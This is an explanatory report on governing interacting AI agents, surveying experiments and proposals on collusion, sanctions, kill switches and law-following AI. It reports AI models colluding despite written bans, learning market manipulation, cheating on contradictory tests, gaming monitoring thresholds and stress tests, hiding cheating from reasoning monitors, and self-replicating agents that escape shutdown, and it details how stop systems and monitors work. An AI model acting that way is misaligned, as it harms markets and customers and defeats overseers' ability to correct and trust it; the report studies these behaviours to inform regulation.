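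| Monitoring with penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban prohibited dividing up the market and included a warning that somebody might be monitoring the models' decisions. The ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. So using a variety of models may not reduce collusion, even though it helps a lot against correlated failure.

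These were small models from 2025 in a market with only two firms. But Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from real petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing began in 2017. They warn that a developer could collude indirectly by selling competing shops agents that are good at keeping prices high.

Economists disagree about how sophisticated collusion between pricing programs is. Some think the programs collude because they try too few alternatives, in which case forcing them to experiment more would lower prices. Either way, this is a problem for competition authorities, because they usually look for an agreement between firms, and there may not be one.

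### A trader that learned to slant its posts

Several programs can also cause harm together while each looks harmless on its own. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a simulated stock market that replayed real orders for eight companies and one fund. One agent learned to trade by trial and error, and its only reward was the change in the value of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds, it chose one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another for a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A language model then wrote a social media post about the stock in that mood.

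A simpler automated trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction they leaned. Nobody told the learning agent what its second number did.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could post and 180 in which it couldn't. Its average profit was about 50% higher when it could post, at roughly $803 a session compared with $533, and it did better in seven of the nine securities. The trader that read the posts lost 14% more. Byrd compares this to a "pump and dump", in which someone talks up a share they own and then sells it.

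The 50% is a rough figure. Profits varied enormously between trials, Byrd gives no significance test, and the agent was tested on the same hours of data it had trained on. The reader's extra loss was only about $2.50 a session, which can't explain an extra $270. Most of the gain presumably came from the replayed orders, and real traders might have noticed what the agent was doing.

However, other experiments have also produced market manipulation. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023), a profit-seeking agent discovered spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump strategy in an artificial market.

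Byrd also found a partial remedy for spoofing. He trained a program to recognise it and used that program to adjust the agent's rewards and actions. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing. This works only if the deployer is willing to give up the extra profit or is forced to.

### Rules that assess one system at a time

An inspector who examined Byrd's programs separately would find one that picks numbers, one that writes posts and one that reads them. If the inspector examined either of the two firms alone, they would find a business legally choosing its own output. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the theoretical companion to the collusion experiment, describes this as "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that behave well alone can slide together into collusion that audits of single agents can't detect.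 *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a similar gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

The main official frameworks mostly assess single systems or organisations. The EU AI Act regulates a "machine-based system" with "varying levels of autonomy" (quoted in Osmond and Jego, 2026, *Mind the Gap*), and divides duties between the provider that develops it and the deployer that uses it. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults that arise from their interaction with other systems. But each provider has to meet that duty for its own product, so two pricing agents that each work perfectly would both pass.

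The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". This requirement is its best tool against correlated failure, because agents that fail together often share a model. It is less useful against collusion between agents from different developers.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) does not define AI agents separately and relies on testing and evaluating a system throughout its life. Osmond and Jego think such tests are better suited to a system that gives one answer at a time than to an agent that invents its own sequence of steps. Testing is harder still with several agents, because each agent's next step depends on what the others have just done.

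Singapore has gone furthest. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, warns that outcomes become more unpredictable when multiple agents interact in complex ways, and acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything they do is impractical at scale. Version 1.5, released in May 2026, addresses multi-agent risks in more detail, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*.

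Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, although these organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A bank can test its own agents together but can't test them with a competitor's agents, and problems may start when the two banks' agents interact. When the framework came out in January, IMDA was still preparing guidelines for testing agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

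Ruan thinks frameworks like these are broadly adequate inside a company, where somebody has designed the group of agents and can change it, but much less adequate on the open internet, where agents find one another without anyone in charge. Ruan's example is Moltbook, a social network for agents with more than 770,000 registered accounts, of which about 12% were active when researchers studied it. Using a sociological theory from the 1950s, Ruan lists 64 functions that a stable society needs and finds at most 19% of them in the OpenClaw ecosystem. That percentage depends heavily on the theory, and a missing function doesn't prove that anyone has been harmed.

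### Definitions that describe a person

Osmond and Jego reviewed eleven mostly official definitions of agentic AI and found that many describe agents in human terms. Guidance from New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". In a European Commission report, they make "judgment calls and weigh tradeoffs". Osmond and Jego object that such language leads regulators to police a machine's supposed judgement, when they should check things an auditor can inspect, such as its instructions, its permissions and the software around it.

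The advice to check permissions is good, but Osmond and Jego go too far when they write that instructions and permissions strictly limit what an agent does. In the collusion experiment, the instructions banned dividing the market, but the models often did it anyway. An auditor wouldn't have worried about the models' permissions, since each model could only choose how much its own firm produced.

Osmond and Jego also criticise the Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor for defining agentic AI as a group of agents under a coordinator, because a single agent with the right tools can do a lot of harm. They are right, and the definitions also leave out groups that have no coordinator, like the two firms, or the travellers' agents that overloaded the airline's website.

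### Fines for a pattern

In the version of the experiment that reduced collusion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in, the evidence that moves it from one state to another, and the consequences of each state. Each firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended". It can also return to "active".

A program called the Oracle watches the market for four signals:

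- both firms change their output sharply in the same direction;
- their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominates a product;
- a firm concentrates on one product.

When the Oracle finds enough evidence, a second program, the Controller, applies the penalty and records it in a log that nobody can alter. A warning costs nothing. Fines rise from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed number of rounds, such as five. After two good rounds in a row, a firm earns a credit that reduces later fines.

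To deter collusion, penalties have to satisfy *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the cost of the penalty and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' figures, a firm gains about $356 a round by colluding and earns $1,800. A 35% fine would cost it $630, so the institution would need to catch it at least 56% of the time. With a 100% fine, the institution would need to catch it about 20% of the time.

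The institution acted in 81 of 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. This suggests that language models respond to penalties, at least when each round's instructions describe them. The result doesn't show that a ban would work if the models rarely saw anyone enforce it.

The results are also weaker evidence of a benefit to customers than they seem. The experiment used specialisation and market concentration to measure collusion. The Oracle monitored the same two measures, and the notices told penalised firms to diversify, so a model could have obeyed by making some of each product while keeping total output low. Total profits fell by about 16%, but fines accounted for some of that. Before anyone uses such a system on real shops, it would be worth measuring how much prices fall. The paper warns that models may learn to game fixed thresholds, and it calls for tests with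 three or more firms and with firms that can talk to each other.

### Building limits into the market

Hadfield and Koh start from the institutions that human markets already depend on. Besides registering agents, they suggest licensing them for particular kinds of work, as governments license lawyers, and perhaps restricting some agents to trading on approved platforms, where somebody can monitor them. They also want records of past conduct but are unsure how long these should last. A permanent record deters cheating, but it could also shut out an agent over one accidental breach and send all the business to a few agents with long, clean histories.

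Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more detailed plan in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They are concerned that a network of specialised agents could become as capable as a human at most tasks before any single agent does, and that nobody would notice at first. They would have agents trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, where every connection to the outside goes through a monitored gateway. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether somebody designed them and by how easily things pass in and out. If nobody intervenes, the default is a market that nobody designed and that things enter and leave freely.

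Inside the market, agents would pay for the trouble they cause others. A tiny tax on every message between agents would discourage them from sending thousands of pointless offers. An agent that added text to a shared database would pay more if most of that text was already there, since duplicates make the database slower and less accurate for everyone. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would put down a deposit and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

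Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough, so they propose four layers of defence: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They acknowledge that this works only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. If each layer misses 10% of problems independently, only one problem in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four rely on AI monitors with the same blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through.

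Another idea is to control agents through their supply of computing power. In *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), the people whom an agent affects pay to support or oppose it, and special hardware stops the agent from running without a licence. Support depends more on numbers than on wealth, because the system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who pay 4 each count for 100, while one opponent who pays 36 counts for 36. A separate safety limit on computing power applies however much support the agent has.

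Chandra and colleagues' voting model could give ordinary people some say over an agent that runs, for example, a town's traffic lights. They exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, and they haven't solved the problem of an agent manipulating the people who vote on it. The model also covers only one agent at a time. A thousand agents could each win approval and still use too much of a shared resource together, so somebody would also have to cap their total use.

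### Halts, limits, quotas and stress tests

Regulators of banks, stock markets and fisheries have long dealt with harms that many participants cause together. American stock exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Regulators limit how many contracts one trader can hold in some commodities. Governments set a total catch for a fishery and divide it among the boats. Central banks test whether banks could survive the same recession at the same time.

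| Tool | Use with AI agents | Who could run it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Slows or pauses agents when activity jumps | A stock exchange or payment network | Live prices and transaction volumes |
| Position limit | Caps the share of an essential service that runs on one model | The regulator for that industry | Which model each firm uses, including retrained versions |
| Quota | Caps the total use of something agents share | Whoever owns it, such as the airline with the website | Requests from each principal |
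| Stress test | Exposes many agents to the same shock and counts how many fail | A regulator or licensed auditor | Working copies of the firms' agents and a realistic test market |

Each tool suits a different harm. A halt is useful against a cascade but not against collusion, since colluding firms can keep prices high without any sudden movement. Quotas deal with congestion if they apply to each principal rather than each agent. Otherwise a traveller could get a bigger share of the airline's website by starting more copies of an agent. Position limits reduce correlated failure, and stress tests can reveal its extent.

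Tomašev and colleagues would first raise fees for the fastest agents or limit how often they can act, and would pause the whole market only if that failed. Triggers for these steps might include a sudden rise in trading between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. But capable agents may learn to stay just below any trigger they know about, so Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the exact triggers secret, as auditors do.

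This seems to conflict with the governance graph, which relies on public rules because a penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't know about it. The two can probably be combined. In the collusion experiment, the published examples of notices named the patterns being monitored and the possible penalties, but not the exact thresholds. A regulator could do the same, and let a court see the thresholds if a firm challenged its fine.

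Stress tests are also easy to game. Hadfield and Koh note that banks tend to game theirs, and an AI agent may recognise a test and behave better than usual. A regulator could check the results against records of real incidents. If failures looked independent in the test, but 200 agents then failed on the same morning, the regulator would need to change the test.

### Who controls the controls

These measures give considerable power to whoever runs the market or sets the limits. A large platform could see its competitors' transactions, choose their fees and decide when to suspend their agents. Deposits and audits would also add to the burden that credentials place on small firms. Hadfield and Koh already expect AI agents to give large businesses an advantage, because a company can copy what one agent learns to all its other agents.

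Tomašev and colleagues accept that their plan needs some central infrastructure, and that a powerful company, or even the agents themselves, might take control of it and use it against everyone else. They suggest taxing excessive accumulation of computing power, requiring less disclosure from small firms, and letting licensed private auditors compete to enforce public standards. Competition might make auditing cheaper, but auditors that depend on fees from the firms they audit have a reason to be lenient.

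The objection is strongest against a single marketplace for all agents, but nobody needs to build one to start setting limits. Stock exchanges and payment networks already have the data needed for a halt, and banking regulators can ask banks which models they use. A competition authority can collect shops' prices from their websites without any platform's help. A business that sells agents should not run the limits that apply to its competitors.

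A position limit would constrain even the largest developers, because their customers would have to buy some models elsewhere. But those customers may struggle to find enough good alternatives. If only three developers made models good enough for a hospital, a 10% limit on each would leave 70% of the work to worse models or to people. A 40% limit would be workable, but one flaw could then stop 400 of the 1,000 agents on the same day. Regulators might therefore start with services such as payments and emergency calls, where many agents failing at once would do the most damage, and tighten the limit as more good models become available.

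## Stopping and sanctioning an agent that has copies

Halts and quotas limit what agents can do before anyone knows which ones will cause harm. Once an agent has done harm, a court or regulator also has to stop it from doing more, and would like other agents to behave better.

Prison stops a fraudster from cheating anyone outside until his release, and it may deter other people from fraud. He may also reform, although prisons are not very good at reforming people. A fine may deter him but doesn't disable him, because he is still free to commit fraud. A ban on running companies disables him for one kind of business. Destroying a dangerous dog disables it but doesn't deter other dogs.

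Copying undermines disabling more than any other aim of sanctions. Imprisoning a fraudster removes him from his job, but a regulator who deletes one instance of an agent leaves the other copies running. Correction may be much easier with agents than with people, because a developer that retrains a model can change every copy on its servers, while a prison has to reform people one at a time and may not succeed. It is harder to say whether sanctions can still deter an agent that has copies, and the answer depends partly on experiments that researchers have only recently begun to run.

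### Five ways to stop an agent

The available measures differ in who can take them and in how much harmless work they interrupt.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it stops | Innocent use it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End an instance | The deployer, or whoever runs the servers | One copy | One task, perhaps half finished |
| Revoke a credential | The principal or the issuer | Dealings with businesses that check credentials | Everything else the agent and its sub-agents do with that credential |
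| Cut off computing power | The cloud company or model provider | Every agent on the account | All the customer's other work on that account |
| Withdraw the model | The developer, for copies on its own servers | All of those copies | Every customer's use of the model |
| Retrain the model | The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights | The fault, in copies that use the new weights | Little, if the old version can safely run in the meantime |

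Ending an instance makes sense if only that instance has gone wrong, for example because it has read a web page with hidden instructions. If the fault is in the weights, the next copy will have it too. Deployers often set up software to restart automatically after a crash, so an order to end an instance should forbid restarting it.

The other extreme is to withdraw the model. In the earlier example of 10,000 deployers, doing so for a day would prevent ten harms and interrupt 999,990 harmless tasks. That would be sensible if each harm was the loss of someone's entire pension, but not if each was a wrongly refused refund.

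Developers sometimes withdraw a model and correct it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and released only for limited internal use. When the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The pause can't have inconvenienced many people. A hospital that relied on a model for its appointments would suffer much more from a pause, which is a good reason to make such deployers keep a second model ready.

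### Thirty-five seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its own models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. If the system breaks down, the models stop too.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models read the research models' reasoning and actions, and can raise an alarm or pause a job themselves. To stop a job, they send its number to Control Room, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request. The stop is delayed because that software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every step. OpenAI hopes to remove this delay.

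A 35-second delay between deciding to stop a job and stopping it is very short for a single agent. At the average pace of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, it would have allowed three or four more actions. But if a job runs 5,000 copies and each takes one action a second, they can complete up to 175,000 actions in that time. If one action in 1,000 does harm, that is up to 175 harmful actions after somebody has decided to stop the job.

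The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. If a person needs five minutes to read an alert and decide, the copies complete another 1.5 million actions. Faster decisions or a speed limit would therefore help much more than removing the last 35 seconds. If each copy could take only one action a minute that affected outsiders, the 5,000 copies would complete about 2,900 such actions in 35 seconds.

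Halting a model doesn't undo what it has done, and a program the agent has started on another computer may keep running. A bank could hold each transfer by an agent for ten minutes before making it final. Since the five minutes and 35 seconds in the example is less than that, the bank could then cancel all of the transfers.

Control Room covers OpenAI's most advanced research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down models in its public services, so it may not be able to stop a customer's agents within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, presents different safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A regulator would want all of these stopping systems tested regularly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in September that an earlier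 kill switch had failed.

### When nobody can switch it off

Some systems have no company behind them that can shut them down. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, examine AI that runs over decentralised networks, where no single party controls all of the model, the computers and the money. They describe two ways the law can fail. In an "accountability gap", the authorities have nobody to hold responsible, for example because whoever launched the agent is anonymous. In an "incapacitation gap", they know who is responsible, but that person can't stop the system.

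Their main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from by pooling many people's money. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain as a program that nobody can alter. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running.

Hu and Rong think AI agents have already reached a similar position. In a project called Spore.fun, agents run on openly available models inside sealed hardware that even the machine's owner can't inspect. They hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing, and start new agents when the market value of their tokens passes a threshold, and they have produced five generations this way. According to Hu and Rong, the people who launched the project can't inspect the agents, seize their funds or shut them down. A company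 could unplug one of its machines, but it might not know which one is running an agent.

An A-corp would close only the accountability gap. Victims would have a named owner to sue, but Hu and Rong warn that an owner who couldn't stop the agents either would just take the blame for a system he didn't control. A court could seize assets held by the company, but not cryptocurrency to which only an agent had the key.

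Hu and Rong would instead build limits into the networks that such agents use. They discuss two draft standards for Ethereum:

- ERC-8004 creates registers of agents' identities, reputations and checked work. Other users can't find an unregistered agent through these registers, and it can't build up a reputation there.
- ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job. It can also refuse to fund a job for an agent with a poor reputation.

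These standards would protect a customer's money without anyone having to find the agent's principal. However, they affect only agents that use them, and an agent can move to a network with looser rules. *PAVE* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Those trained to reason at length consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it. The standards also pose a political problem, since a few programmers would be writing rules for everyone. Hu and Rong want the public to be able to challenge and revise such rules, which is difficult if the rules are part of a program nobody can alter.

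Rules addressed to people can still have some effect when either gap exists, though Hu and Rong write that either one is enough to defeat them. By their own account, sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through Tornado Cash, because intermediaries obeyed them even though the program couldn't. A prison sentence like Pertsev's can also discourage other programmers from launching something they won't be able to stop, though Hu and Rong count his as a failure of deterrence because the program kept running. Legislators could make it an offence to launch a powerful agent without a working off switch, much as some countries forbid people to release certain animals into the wild. That would not deter everyone who can launch an agent anonymously, but it would give known developers a reason to keep control of their agents.

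### Whether a penalty changes what an agent does

Stopping agents would matter less if the threat of a penalty could keep them from doing harm. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to avoid penalties just as they already avoid slow or expensive routes to a goal. The agent doesn't need feelings for this to work. Arbel and colleagues point out that even *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins.

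The argument holds only if the penalty sets the agent's goal back by more than the offence would advance it, and the agent finds out about the penalty while it is working. Researchers have tested the second condition more than the first, usually by describing a penalty in the agent's instructions.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A new state regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for printer cartridges, while an uncertified one offered faster delivery and better quality for $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the penalty, and usually ran each combination 25 times.

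Ten of the twelve models always obeyed when they were told the rule firmly and no fine was mentioned. The models were then also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule.

| Model | Obeyed a firm rule with no fine mentioned | Obeyed the same rule with a small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |
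| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini went back to 100% compliance. This looks like a cost calculation, and it resembles the result of a well-known study in which day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. A legislator who wants agents to obey a rule might do better to set no fine than a trivial one.

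The fine in this experiment would have fallen on the company, not the model. The results therefore only partly support Arbel and colleagues, because they show that some models take account of penalties but that the penalties don't have to fall on the models themselves. This is encouraging for ordinary liability, since a regulator who fines companies heavily enough may also influence their agents without deciding what counts as one agent.

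The threat of being caught doesn't always deter cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while two Claude models never cheated. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change had no clear effect after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

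Adding one sentence worked much better. When Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, there was no cheating in any of the 280 attempts, including those by two further models. But in the collusion experiment, a written ban had almost no effect. This is probably because the programming models had two conflicting instructions and the new sentence made clear which to follow, whereas the models in the collusion experiment still had a profitable reason to disobey the ban.

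Ozer and Nti's results are also a warning about tests that only ask models what they would do. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut in their hypothetical dilemmas.

### From one task to the next

All these models were responding to something they had read during the same task. Deterrence normally also relies on people remembering past punishments. A fraudster who leaves prison remembers it, and his former colleagues remember that he went. A new instance of a model has no information about sanctions on earlier instances unless somebody provides it or retrains the model.

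A simulation comes closer to testing whether punishment has a lasting effect. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents running on the same Grok model in a simulated town. The agents could work, vote and talk, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and offenders lost points when a report was proven. In the study where agents could report from anywhere, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

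This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because Anchor was an unusual offender. Its instructions were to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more of the conflict it was looking for. The sanctions didn't set back Anchor's goal, so they failed the first of Arbel and colleagues' conditions.

Intimidating someone also gained more points than it lost on average. It earned 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even when every true report led to a sanction, the average loss was therefore about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points. Intimidation would have stopped being worthwhile only if the reporting rate exceeded 38%. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when proof was certain, compared with 28 when it depended on witnesses. However, their instructions also said that proof was certain,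 so they may have behaved better because they read about enforcement, not because they saw it.

Refusing harmful actions worked far better than punishing them. When the software checked each action first and blocked all four kinds of crime, the agents committed none. But whoever runs the check has to be honest. In another version, the organisation running the platform cheated, letting 71 of its own side's crimes through and upholding all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues prevented this with a shared record that each organisation checked for itself. They had designed the record system themselves, and nobody attacked it in the tests.

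Experiments with simpler games have had mixed results. In a public goods game, players can put money into a shared pot or keep it and still benefit from what the others put in. People usually contribute more when they can punish free-riders. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), being able to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), some models cooperated as well as people did, but they preferred rewarding good players to punishing bad ones. Regulators could try rewards too, for example by giving agents with a clean record a higher spending limit.

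A deployer has three practical ways to preserve the lesson of a punishment: saving it in a long-lived agent's memory, putting it in every new agent's instructions, or having the developer retrain the model. Instructions are the cheapest, and they may work surprisingly well. When Okamoto and colleagues told models only about the environmental rule and a small fine, Grok obeyed 8% of the time. When they added that a similar company had been fined, it obeyed 92% of the time. One sentence added to a shared set of instructions can reach 5,000 new copies at once, but the effect lasts only as long as the deployer keeps the sentence there.

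Retraining lasts longer, but it corrects an agent rather than punishes it. It can also teach models to hide cheating from monitors that read their reasoning, as earlier research cited by Ozer and Nti found. So far, there is fairly good evidence that agents respond to penalties described within a task, but very weak evidence that punishing one agent makes later copies behave better without any reminder.

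### Training agents to obey the law

A different approach is to make agents obey the law whether or not anyone would punish them. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name "law-following AI". They want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. If an employer tells such an agent to forge an invoice, it should refuse even if nobody would find out.

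If a developer builds obedience to the law into a model's weights, every copy has it from its first task, so no court has to find the right instance or wait for a harm. An error about the law would spread in the same way. If the model wrongly treated customers' deposits as the shop's to keep, its copies might keep thousands of them. But once a court had ruled on the point, the developer could correct every copy on its servers.

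Some models already behave a little like this. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the firmly worded rule whether or not the researchers mentioned a small fine. But when the researchers stated the rule less firmly, described a small fine and had an employee say that the purchase was urgent, each of the twelve models obeyed in at most 9% of runs. An added instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, brought only Qwen back to 100%. GPT-OSS recovered to 45%, and three others stayed at zero. These were mostly small or older models, and the experiment tested an instruction rather than training. Still, developers would have to train and test law-following agents under deadlines, which are common in real offices.

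Vague laws are harder for an agent to follow. It can easily learn not to hack a booking system, but it can't look up exactly how much care is "reasonable". Nor can it know whether two pricing agents break competition law by keeping prices high without an agreement, because even lawyers aren't sure. Copying makes some clear rules vague too. Suppose the law lets each buyer purchase four concert tickets, and an agent starts 50 copies that buy four each. Every copy keeps to the limit, but together they buy 200. O'Keefe accepts that courts may need new rules for when several instances count as the same actor. Until courts have those rules, an agent in doubt should ask its principal, or refuse if the possible harm is serious.

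Laws also differ between countries, and sometimes conflict. A court in one country may order a company to hand over customers' messages that another country's privacy law forbids it to send. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) draws its test instructions separately from Chinese and American court cases. A developer could train an agent to follow the law both where its deployer is based and where its action takes effect, and to ask a human when the two conflict. That would settle many commercial cases, but it would be a poor answer for an agent that a government ordered to identify dissidents. O'Keefe writes of "a broad suite of existing laws", but somebody would still have to decide which laws to include.

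Some developers will decline to train their agents to follow the law, since an agent that never refuses may sell well. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also retrain it to ignore the law, and Hu and Rong note that a single consumer graphics chip can be enough. Legislators could require law-following training from large developers, and insurers could charge more to cover agents without it. Neither measure would stop a criminal who retrains an open model at home, and every copy he made would be as likely to break the law as the first. Banks and cloud companies would still have to refuse those copies one account at a time.
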